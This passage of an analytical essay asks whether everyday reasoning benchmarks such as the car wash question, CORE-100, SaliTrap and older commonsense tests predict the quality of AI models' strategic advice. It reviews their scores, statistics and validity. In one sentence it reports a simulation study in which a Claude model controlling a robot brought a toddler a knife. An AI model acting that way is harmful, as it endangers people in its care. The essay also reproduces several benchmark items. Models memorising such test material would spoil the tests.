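A score of zero means the model is equally likely to answer walking or driving, and a positive score means walking is more likely. Six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. The lowest average, 2.2, means walking was about nine times as likely as driving. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, whose average of −2.4 means driving was about 11 times as likely as walking.

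The researchers then varied the distance to the car wash, using 14 values from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. A model that treats the car's presence as a requirement should favour driving to the car wash at every distance. This table gives the shortest distance tested at which each model preferred to drive.

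| Model | Coffee shop | Car wash |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 m | 10 m |

All seven models were more inclined to recommend driving to the car wash than to the coffee shop, so the need for the car had some effect on each of them. But Qwen3-32B still recommended walking to a car wash a kilometre away. Each model's car wash scores follow much the same S-shaped curve over distance as its coffee shop scores, but lower. The correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80 for every model. Li and colleagues conclude that the prerequisite shifts the decision but does not determine it.

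They apply this conclusion to GPT-OSS-120B too, even though it got the car wash right at every distance. Its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away, so a modest push toward driving was enough to change its answer. Its car wash curve also kept falling as the distance grew. This decline is weak evidence on its own, because even a model that fully understood that the car has to be at the car wash could become more confident in driving when the trip is longer. That objection doesn't apply to the other six models, whose answers changed from walking to driving.

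Wunderlich's ten runs provide better evidence against GPT-OSS-120B. The model also had to give its reasoning in those runs, and it answered correctly only once. The same model can therefore pass or fail nearly the same question depending on how the tester collects the answer.

Another scenario shows how hard it is to write a question with one right answer. The user has a flat tyre and wants a new one from a shop 80 metres away. Li and colleagues mark driving as correct, although driving on a flat tyre can ruin the wheel. Yet in their list of hidden prerequisites for a larger test, they give driving on a flat tyre as an example of an action whose precondition doesn't hold.

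Distance may also be an unusually strong cue. Another experiment varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't do the job. Five of six models, at every price, chose the shop that could do it, although the scores still changed with the price.

### Five kinds of prerequisite

The larger test, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), examines whether a model that fails to account for the car also misses requirements in general, a question the theory of situation models leaves open. Of its 500 prompts, 142 are basic scenarios with a hidden prerequisite, and most of the rest are variants of these. Each scenario combines one of four tempting cues, such as closeness or low cost, with one of five kinds of prerequisite. Li and colleagues ran 14 models ten times on each prompt and had another model grade the answers. Human graders agreed with that model on about 90 per cent of a sample of 300 answers.

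| Prerequisite | Example | Mean accuracy | Correlation with presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% | |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 0.85 |
| Validity | A car needs sound tyres before it sets off | 93.3% | 0.60 |
| Scope | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% | 0.33 |
| Procedure | The shop has to be open | 81.7% | 0.38 |

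The models did much worse on presence questions than on any other type. Llama 4 Scout got 29.4 per cent of the presence questions right but 92.6 per cent of the scope questions. So for most of these models, failing the car wash question is weak evidence of how often they overlook other requirements.

The last column shows how strongly the 14 models' published scores on presence questions correlate with their scores on each other kind of question. The correlation is strong for capability but weak for scope and procedure. An adviser on an embargo needs scope and procedure more, for example to know what an agency has the power to do or which approval must come first. These figures are rough because there are only 14 models. A correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.7.

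Even the strong correlation might not reflect skill at noticing prerequisites. The cautious or laborious option is correct in all 142 scenarios, so a model that generally prefers such options will do well on every kind of scenario. The results for the variants suggest that this happens. In 141 variants, the researchers rewrote the scenario so that the prerequisite no longer applied, for instance by having the user walk to the car wash to buy a gift card. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these. The two GPT-OSS models had the lowest scores when the prerequisite applied and the highest when it didn't.

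Li and colleagues don't treat this as proof, because the rewrites changed too many other things. The two versions differed in length by ten words on average, and the researchers checked 100 of the pairs and found only four close enough to count as the same question with one fact changed.

Accuracy also rose as the cue weakened. In 19 scenarios, the researchers wrote strong, medium and weak versions of the same cue, such as a car wash 50 metres away, ten minutes' walk away or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70 per cent with the strong cue, 76 per cent with the medium one and 84 per cent with the weak one. The score on a single question therefore depends partly on the distance it uses.

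### Pairs that differ by one fact

Li and colleagues built a third test, CORE-100, to distinguish noticing a prerequisite from habitual caution. It has 100 scenarios, each in two nearly identical versions. In one scenario, the object to be moved is a couch in the first version and a lamp in the second. Nobody can carry the couch alone, so the right choice for the couch is wrong for the lamp.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that a model chooses the action the prerequisite demands when the prerequisite applies, and $p_R$ the probability that it chooses the same action once the researchers have removed the prerequisite. Selectivity is the difference between them, and balanced accuracy puts it on the familiar scale where guessing earns one half:

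$$S=p_A-p_R,\qquad \text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{p_A+(1-p_R)}{2}=\frac{1+S}{2}.$$

A model that always says to drive is right whenever the car has to come along, so $p_A=1$ and it would get full marks on an ordinary test. But it also says to drive to buy the gift card, so $p_R=1$, $S=0$ and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 also had $p_A=1.00$, so an ordinary test couldn't distinguish it from the model that always says to drive. Its $p_R$ was 0.18, which gives a selectivity of about 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.91.

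Ordinary accuracy is just $p_A$. Subtracting balanced accuracy from it gives

$$p_A-\frac{1+S}{2}=\frac{p_R-(1-p_A)}{2}.$$

So an ordinary test overrates a model whenever the model infers nonexistent prerequisites ($p_R$) more often than it misses real ones ($1-p_A$). All ten models tested on CORE-100 in July 2026 met this condition.

| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
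| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
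| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

Paired scoring changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first to fourth, GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth, and DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second. The order near the top is uncertain because the 95 per cent intervals for selectivity overlap. DeepSeek V4 Pro's is 0.82 to 0.92 and Claude Opus 4.6's is 0.74 to 0.89, so a different hundred scenarios might reverse their order. GPT-5.4's interval, 0.52 to 0.70, is below both.

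Only DeepSeek V4 Pro beat the human score of 0.867, but that score overstates how well people do. The researchers started with 141 scenarios and kept only those where at least four of five raters agreed on the right action in each version. This rule keeps $p_A$ at or above 0.8 and $p_R$ at or below 0.2 for every scenario, so the raters were guaranteed a selectivity of at least 0.6, while the models had no guaranteed minimum. The raters had also received training, unlike the 10,000 people who saw the car wash question.

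The models again did worst on questions like the car wash one, where something has to be present. Across the ten models, $p_A$ averaged 0.73 on the 16 presence scenarios and at least 0.92 on each of the other four kinds. GPT-5.4 is the clearest example, choosing correctly 47 per cent of the time on presence scenarios and every time on the other kinds. When the user wanted new tyres from a shop across the street, the models said to drive only 46 per cent of the time on average. The opposite error, assuming a prerequisite that didn't exist, was about equally common for all five kinds.

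Answers to such pairs also need careful grading. In a separate check, Li and colleagues gave a GPT-5.4 grader the same note on the prerequisite for both versions of each scenario. When the prerequisite didn't apply, the grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no mistakes when it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response.

### Impossible tasks

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, SaliTrap, uses longer questions in which the whole task is impossible. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand with a funnel whose bottom must stay open. The question includes the distance, the walking pace, the cost per trip and a limit of 8 kilograms per load, and the model has to say how many trips the worker needs. Dividing 300 by 8 and rounding up gives 38, but the sand would run out of the funnel. Other questions involve a lighter under water, studying to raise the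 mark on an exam that is already over, and paying a supermarket in amusement-park tokens.

The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8 per cent of the 1,145 questions, and eight models avoided it in fewer than 30 per cent. These rates don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers tried out draft questions on four strong models, kept those that the models failed, and rewrote those that the models passed. All four were also among the 12 in the final test. The low scores are therefore partly a result of how the questions were selected and rewritten.

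The scoring is also strict, because a model fails if it points out the problem and then does the calculation anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44 per cent of the questions and avoided the trap on another 27 per cent, so it identified the problem early in about 71 per cent of them. By the same measure, Claude Opus 4.7 identified it in about 68 per cent. Some of the answers that fail this way are consequence-blind, because they say the plan can't work and then supply it. But a reply that recommends a bucket and adds that 8-kilogram loads would take 38 trips seems quite useful.

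These answers are also the basis for the claim that models have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it. Wu and colleagues took the cases where four of the models had noticed the trap and complied, removed the story and the numbers, and asked only whether the thing was possible. The models answered correctly in 90 to 97 per cent of cases. This result is convincing for those cases but unsurprising, because the models had already mentioned the problem. The researchers didn't repeat the check on answers that never mentioned the problem, where the claim is more interesting and less certain.

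SaliTrap and CORE-100 both test hidden prerequisites, so if they measure the same thing, they should rank models similarly. Four models have results on both tests, and their order on one is close to the reverse of their order on the other. On CORE-100, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most selective, followed by DeepSeek R1, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On SaliTrap, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 44.5 per cent, followed by GPT-5.4 with 41.2, DeepSeek R1 with 23.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 14.4. Four models are too few to establish a negative relation, and the tests differ in several ways. CORE-100 offers a choice of two answers in English, while SaliTrap's questions are in Chinese and open-ended. Still, an organisation screening these four models would choose a different one depending on which test it used.

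The same thing happens within SaliTrap. Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 overall but did worse on questions like the one about the funnel, where a tool lacks something the task needs. On those questions, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 30.3 per cent of the traps and GPT-5.5 avoided 52.8 per cent.

### Whether prompting fixes the problem

If better prompts reliably made models notice prerequisites, an organisation could fix a weak model instead of rejecting it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually passed the car wash test once Jo's prompt made it write out the situation and the task first. In all 17 successes it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in all three failures as getting the person there. This is a good sign that stating the goal helped. But Jo never tested a version where walking was correct, so the prompt may also have made the model more likely to recommend driving in general.

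The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, attributes the technique's collapse inside a longer commercial prompt to instructions to give the main point first. In one reply, the model wrote "Short answer: Walk" and then correctly explained why the car had to be there. In one version of that prompt, six of 20 replies correctly recommended driving, but only two of those six mentioned that the car was needed, as did five of the other 14. Jo's software found these mentions by matching phrases and may have missed some. Even so, replies that recommended driving were about as likely to give the right reason as those that didn't.

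Li and colleagues tried a similar remedy on HOB by having the models list the necessary conditions before answering. The share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right all ten times rose from 65.8 to 74.8 per cent, and Llama 4 Scout's rose from 51.2 to 57.8. But Llama's whole improvement came from scenarios where the prerequisite didn't apply. In the scenarios where it did apply, which the prompt was meant to help with, Llama's share fell from 66.9 to 57.0 per cent.

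On CORE-100, most of the gains disappeared. The researchers tested three prompts on four models and announced the 12 comparisons in advance. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only one prompt improved selectivity on any model, by 0.04. A fourth prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable, lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. The model answered as well as before when the prerequisite applied, but it started applying prerequisites that weren't there.

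Wu and colleagues report much larger gains. When they added an instruction to check first whether the tools and conditions made the task possible, GLM-5.1's avoidance rate rose from 25.9 to 57.4 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4 to 42.5. But every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would score 100 per cent. The test would also need possible tasks, such as moving the sand with a bucket, to show whether the instruction made models better at spotting impossible tasks or just more likely to object.

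CORE-100 doesn't prove that these gains are illusory. Its four models already chose correctly in 87 to 100 per cent of cases when the prerequisite applied, so a prompt could hardly raise that figure, whereas GLM-5.1 had a lot of room to improve. The two teams also used different prompts on different models. But DeepSeek R1's results with the fourth prompt show that a prompt can make a model suspect a hidden prerequisite more often without making it better at telling when one applies, and SaliTrap's scoring would count that as an improvement.

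### Newer models

The models in these studies are no longer the best available. In spring 2026, chorrocks used the single-question method from *The Carwash Test* on systems up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and reported that most still failed. Each result comes from one answer in a new chat, which can be misleading, as Sonar's results show. There seem to be no published results from Wunderlich's test, HOB, CORE-100 or SaliTrap for the models released in autumn 2026. Those models may well do better, partly because the question is now famous.

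The closest recent evidence is *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), which tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when they only had to describe what they would do, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same scenarios. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, and none of them tests hidden prerequisites. Still, current models gave good answers about an everyday situation and then acted badly in it, which is a reason to be careful with any test that consists only of written questions.

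### What a pass and a fail show

CORE-100 has 100 pairs of questions, and in each pair the prerequisite applies in one version but not the other. Testing ten models on every pair gives 1,000 cases. Based on each model's most frequent choice, the models were right in 936 cases when the prerequisite applied. In 216 of those (23 per cent), they chose the same action when it no longer applied. In the cases each model got right with the prerequisite, DeepSeek V4 Pro switched to a different action 88 per cent of the time once the prerequisite was removed, compared with only 51 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. A correct answer to an unpaired question is therefore decent evidence that a strong model noticed the prerequisite, but close to worthless as evidence for a weak model, which is the kind a screening test is meant to catch.

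A failure is easier to interpret than a pass. The models chose wrongly in 63 cases where the prerequisite applied, and in 62 of these they gave the same answer when it didn't apply, so nearly every failure was a real case of consequence-blind reasoning. Repeated failure on the car wash question is good evidence that a model has this fault when something has to be brought along on a short trip, but not that the fault is wider, as GPT-5.4's results on the other four kinds of prerequisite show.

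For errands, premise 2 is roughly true of paired questions that cover several kinds of prerequisite, and doubtful for a single question like the car wash. Premise 1 gets less support. None of these tests includes another party who responds to what the user does, and the researchers deliberately left out questions whose answers people might dispute. Li and colleagues dropped one about where to take a broken bone because many urgent-care clinics do treat simple fractures, so the right advice depends on the clinic and the fracture. Advice about a war or a merger usually depends on uncertain facts too, so the same rule would have excluded most questions about it.

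## Commonsense benchmarks and what they predict

Premise 3 is that, among models with similar general capability scores, those that do better on everyday tests also give better high-stakes advice. The closest evidence comes from commonsense benchmarks, the multiple-choice question sets that AI researchers have used for more than a decade to measure everyday reasoning. Their history is also relevant to premise 4, because scores on several of them rose until the best models scored nearly the same.

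### Five benchmarks and how they wore out

The computer scientists Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern introduced the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2012. Each item contains an ambiguous pronoun, and changing one word changes what the pronoun refers to. Yamakoshi and colleagues used sentences of this kind about Paul's phone call to George. Four larger benchmarks came out in 2019 and 2020.

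| Benchmark | Sample question, paraphrased | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | A trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big. What is too big? | The trophy |
| WinoGrande | Robert got up at nine and Samuel at six, so he had less time before school. Who did? | Robert |
| HellaSwag | A woman is trying to wash a dog that keeps running away. What happens next? | She gets it wet and it runs off again |
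| Physical IQA | How can you lift an egg yolk with a plastic bottle? | Squeeze the bottle, touch the yolk and let go |
| Social IQA | Alex spills the food she has just cooked. What will she want to do next? | Mop up |

A model can pass tests like these without common sense if the answers contain artefacts, which are accidental clues to the right choice. A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, for example, so another model might reject them because they sound machine-written. The benchmark's creators tried to prevent this by keeping wrong endings that fooled the models of the time, but many bad questions remained. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) lists a later, filtered version of HellaSwag that keeps about 1,500 of some 10,000 questions. A filtered version of Social IQA keeps about 1,300 of 2,000.

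Benchmark artefacts made early progress look better than it was. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) controlled for these artefacts and found that using larger models or adding a few worked examples to the prompt was not enough to reach human performance.

Another problem is that these benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in training data. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for signs of such leaks in MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional exam questions. They hid one wrong option in each of 513 questions and asked six models to fill it in. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14 per cent of the time. A model that had never seen a question would be unlikely to produce the exact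 wording of a wrong answer, although some wrong answers, such as numbers, are guessable. DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced an option exactly, and in a separate check it got only 29 per cent of ordinary MMLU questions right, which suggests that something went wrong in the testing. The study is therefore modest evidence of leaks in MMLU, and it didn't examine the commonsense benchmarks, which have been online for about as long.

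Scores rose quickly, whatever the mix of leaks and real improvement. When HellaSwag came out in 2019, people got over 95 per cent of its questions right and the best models got under 48 per cent. In 2023, OpenAI reported 95.3 per cent for GPT-4. Models also caught up with people on OpenBookQA, which has questions such as whether poison harms a tree, a robot, a house or a car. People get 91.7 per cent of its 500 test questions right. Six of the 22 models in a table in the supplement to *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* beat that score. Only eight questions separate the first model from the fourth, so a buyer choosing among the top four would learn almost nothing from the benchmark.

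### Where current models stand

SimpleBench was an attempt to write everyday questions that models still failed. Its 213 multiple-choice questions cover space, time and social situations, and include trick questions. In one public example, someone puts ice cubes in a hot frying pan over several minutes, and the question gives enough numbers to calculate how many went in. It asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is none, because they melt. As in the car wash question, the prominent numbers suggest a calculation that ignores what would physically happen.

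OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading model of late 2024, scored 41.7 per cent on SimpleBench. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was in first place with 76.4 per cent. On 8 September 2026, Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 per cent and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5, both above the human average of 83.7.

That human average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With only 225 answers, it could easily be off by five points in either direction, so the models' lead of about three points doesn't establish that they beat people in general. The 0.1-point difference between the two models is even less informative, because each model answers every question five times and the difference amounts to about one of its 1,065 answers.

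The test conditions also help the models. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the standard prompt tells a model that it always picks the most realistic answer. Someone asking for advice wouldn't normally include this hint, so a model that needs it could do well on SimpleBench but miss the same kind of problem in ordinary use.

Humanity's First Exam, Google's set of elementary questions, instead makes the test harder by requiring consistent answers. It has 136 groups of four closely related prompts. Faisal (2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the most consistent model in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Across the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested, the share of groups a model got right at least once exceeded the share it got right consistently by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. This gap matters more than the score on a single attempt for an adviser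 that people consult repeatedly.

But little of the exam tests reasoning about consequences. Only 16 of its 544 prompts are classed as commonsense and physical reasoning, and another eight as causal and counterfactual reasoning. A model could fail all 24 and lose less than 5 per cent of its single-attempt score. Visual perception accounts for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, on tasks such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them.

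Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes another recent benchmark that uses pictures. One question shows a library shelf with gaps between the books and asks whether two more would fit. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each wrongly said no on all three attempts. Elorian picked its examples to show failures, so they don't indicate how common such mistakes are. But strong models can still get everyday questions wrong when the answer depends on looking closely. A test of this skill is less useful to an organisation that wants advice on sanctions based mostly on written reports.

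### Disagreement about common sense

A commonsense benchmark's answer key assumes that people agree about what is obvious. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) cites recent audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the answers in some keys. The study then measured how far people agree by asking 2,046 people, nearly all of them in the United States, about 4,407 short statements. Each person read 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether most other people would.

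People often disagreed about the statements. Only 12 of the 21 people who read "eighty per cent of success is showing up" agreed with it. The researchers scored each statement on how close people came to unanimity and how well they predicted the majority's view. When they randomly split the participants into two halves and scored the statements separately in each, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60.

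That figure makes people look somewhat more divided than they are. Each statement had about 23 ratings, so each half had only 11 or 12, and chance must account for some of the difference. The usual correction estimates how consistent the scores would be with the full sample:

$$\frac{2\times 0.60}{1+0.60}=0.75.$$

The choice of statements also matters, because about 38 per cent came from news media, political campaign emails and collections of aphorisms, where disagreement is expected. People agreed more on facts than on opinions, and more about the physical world than about society. An everyday test can therefore have a fairly safe answer key if its questions are about physical facts, such as whether a car has to be at the car wash. Strategic advice is mostly about what other people will do, and Nguyen and colleagues' results give less reason to expect agreement there.

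They also gave the survey to 35 language models and scored each one on how often its own answers matched the majority's view and how often it predicted that view correctly. Twenty-five did worse than the median person. GPT-5, the newest of the models, scored 75.7 per cent, while the much smaller Mistral-7B scored 80.4 per cent. But GPT-5 predicted the majority's view for 79.6 per cent of statements and matched it for only 71.9 per cent. For some statements, then, it predicted the majority's view correctly but gave a different answer itself, which lowered its score without showing a failure of foresight.

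This measure of common sense is almost unrelated to some others. Across 24 models, it had a correlation of 0.22 with ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Its correlation with OpenBookQA scores, calculated from published figures for the 22 models that had them, was about 0.28. With so few models, neither correlation is reliably different from zero. An organisation that screened for "common sense" would get quite different results depending on whose definition it used.

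### From a valid test to a useful one

These problems are common in other benchmarks too. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, selected from 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences. They examined construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and the reviewers accepted as evidence even an argument that the design captured what users want. Just 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Bean and colleagues had 46 of the papers reviewed twice, and the reviewers agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

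They also found that 27 per cent of the papers used at least some questions because they were easy to obtain. They give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use convenient numbers, so a model's score doesn't show how well it would handle awkward ones. The car wash question has a similar weakness as a sample of everyday reasoning. It became famous because models failed it, and wasn't drawn at random from the errands people run.

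A test can have good construct validity, meaning that it measures common sense accurately, and still be useless for choosing an adviser if common sense is unrelated to the quality of advice on, for example, embargoes. Whether test scores predict the quality of advice is a question of criterion validity, and answering it requires scoring the same models on both the test and their advice.

### How Gevers and Daelemans tested prediction

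Gevers and Daelemans ran a study of this kind, but their outcomes were other language tasks rather than advice. They tested 23 open-weight models from six families (series of related models, such as Llama 3). The models had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Researchers tested each model on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Physical IQA and Social IQA, and on a repaired version of each with questions removed or reworded. They also used three control tests that have little to do with common sense, covering grammar, graduate-level science, and some mathematics and formal logic. The outcomes were scores on eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, such as working out where a character mistakenly thinks an object is. If the benchmarks measure a reusable skill, models that do well on them should also do well on these tasks.

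The first analysis used rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two tests and ignores the size of the gaps between them. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ models with no ties, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

If two tests rank four models in the same order except for swapping the top two, the squared rank differences add up to 2 and $\rho$ is 0.8. This measure suits a buyer, who mostly wants to know which model is best.

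A rank correlation can be high just because large models do better at everything. Partial correlation deals with this by removing what other measures already explain. With a single control $z$, such as model size, the formula is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Suppose a benchmark and a task correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at 0.7 with model size. The partial correlation controlling for size is (0.6 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.22, so most of the apparent relation came from size. Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and the control tests together, which is close to what premise 3 requires.

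Finally, they tried to predict how an unfamiliar family would do. They fitted a prediction formula to five families, applied it to the sixth, and repeated this until each family had been left out once. They measured success with

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(\text{actual}-\text{predicted})^2}{\sum(\text{actual}-\text{average})^2}.$$

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, zero means the formula did no better than assigning every model the average score, and a negative value means it did worse. An organisation faces this situation when it has seen how some models perform and wants to judge a new developer's model from its test scores.

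### What the benchmarks predicted

The models ranked quite differently on the benchmarks than on the eight tasks. This table gives the average rank correlation between benchmark scores and task accuracy, and the average number of places a model moved between the two rankings.

| Benchmark | Correlation, original | Correlation, repaired | Places moved, original | Places moved, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
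| Physical IQA | 0.38 | 0.37 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| WinoGrande | 0.34 | 0.25 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| HellaSwag | 0.34 | 0.34 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Social IQA | 0.28 | 0.28 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

An average shift of about six places out of 23 is large. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 7.7 places on average, so the benchmarks did only slightly better than a random order. They were also poor at finding the best models, since the top three on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically had about one model in common.

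Repairing the benchmarks didn't make them better predictors. Most of the repaired versions ranked the models much as the originals did. The exception was WinoWhat, a reworded WinoGrande, which predicted less well. Its rank correlation with the false-belief task was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. Cleaning up a test's questions may still be worthwhile, but a buyer can't assume that it makes the scores better at predicting anything else.

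The correlations varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Those that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons were mostly with the false-belief task and TRIP, a task about physical plausibility. For implicature (what speakers hint at without stating), several correlations were significantly negative on one of the two scoring measures, so models with better benchmark scores tended to do worse on that task.

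When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, family and the control tests, no partial correlation was significant after correction for multiple tests. This is only weak evidence against premise 3, because the study could have missed a real relation. With 23 models and that many controls, a partial correlation must reach roughly 0.5 to be significant in a single test, and more after correction. Some estimates were large, especially between HellaSwag and TRIP.

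The predictions for unseen families were more favourable. The next table gives the best $R^2$ where the researchers report it. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, while macro-F1 gives equal weight to each possible answer, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one.

| Task | What the model has to work out | Questions | $R^2$, accuracy | $R^2$, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
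| False Beliefs | Where someone wrongly thinks an object is | 192 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TRIP | Which short story is physically possible | 100 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Implicature | What a speaker hints at | 121 | not positive | positive |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | 64 | not positive | positive |
| TimeDial | Which time fits a gap in a conversation | 60 | positive | not applicable |
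| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm someone is using | 100 | negative | negative |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | negative | negative |

Adding the benchmark scores to model size and the control tests raised $R^2$ for TRIP accuracy from 0.04 to 0.45. For false beliefs, $R^2$ rose by 0.77, from about −0.28 to about 0.49. The negative starting value means that size and the control tests predicted worse than the average would have, so about 0.28 of the gain only brought the predictions level with the average.

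The control tests were probably too weak a comparison. A small model can do little better than guess at graduate-level science, and a test on which most models guess is a poor measure of their general ability. If Gevers and Daelemans had used the much broader capability scores available to buyers, the commonsense benchmarks might have added less. The best $R^2$ is also somewhat inflated because it is the highest from several versions of the formula.

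### How much this says about advice

In the study, benchmarks didn't generally predict tasks in their own area better than tasks in other areas, and over all the pairs they did slightly worse. Physical and event reasoning was the clearest exception, though not a consistent one. The results therefore give little support for choosing an everyday test because it resembles an organisation's work, such as Social IQA for a model that will advise on negotiations.

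One reason may be that the four original benchmarks largely measure the same thing. The average correlation among them was about 0.92, even though one is about pronouns and another about household tricks. A general factor would produce this pattern, and would also mean that a buyer who had run one benchmark would gain little by running the other three.

TRIP is the outcome closest to the car wash question, because a model must track objects and notice what an action requires. The benchmarks' success in predicting TRIP results therefore supports the idea that everyday tests can predict performance on other everyday questions about actions. But TRIP also closely resembles the benchmarks. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that TRIP and the false-belief task were easier to predict because both, like the benchmarks, involve choosing the option that fits a described situation.

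The scoring may also have contributed. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to each option and counted the most probable one as its choice, rather than having the models write answers. For CEI, SARC7, implicature and presupposition, they also subtracted the probability the model assigned to the answer without the question. They didn't do this for the benchmarks, TRIP or false beliefs, so the two best-predicted tasks were scored the same way as the benchmarks and the two worst-predicted tasks were not.

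Some of the poor predictions may reflect noise in the outcomes. CEI had only 31 questions, so a model's accuracy could be off by nearly 20 percentage points by chance, and no benchmark could predict that error. Noise is a less convincing explanation for implicature, which had 121 questions, because it should weaken a correlation rather than make it significantly negative.

However, the 23 models varied widely in size, and wide differences in ability usually make a correlation easier to find. If the benchmarks ranked such a varied group this poorly, they would probably do worse with the few strong models that an army or hospital would consider. This is an extrapolation, because the models tested all date from 2022 to 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

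The study differs from premise 3 most in the outcomes it measures. None of its eight tasks requires a model to recommend anything, and nobody responds to what the model chooses. The study also didn't include paired tests such as CORE-100, or SaliTrap's impossible tasks, so a better everyday test might still predict more. The benchmarks it did include didn't reliably predict whether a model could recognise sarcasm or a hint. Forecasting how a rival government will replace its steel is much further from everyday common sense, so the benchmarks may predict that even less well.

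## Foresight in strategic advice

Other people's reactions change what a strategic adviser has to foresee and make good advice much harder to recognise. This is a problem for premise 3, because showing that an everyday test predicts good strategic advice requires some way of telling good advice from bad.

### What an adviser on strategy has to foresee

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a 1936 paper by the American sociologist Robert Merton, gives five reasons why deliberate actions often have results that nobody expected. People may not know enough. They may make an error, often by assuming that whatever worked last time will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider what comes after it. Their values may demand an action regardless of its consequences. A public prediction can also change how people behave, so that the prediction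 doesn't come true.

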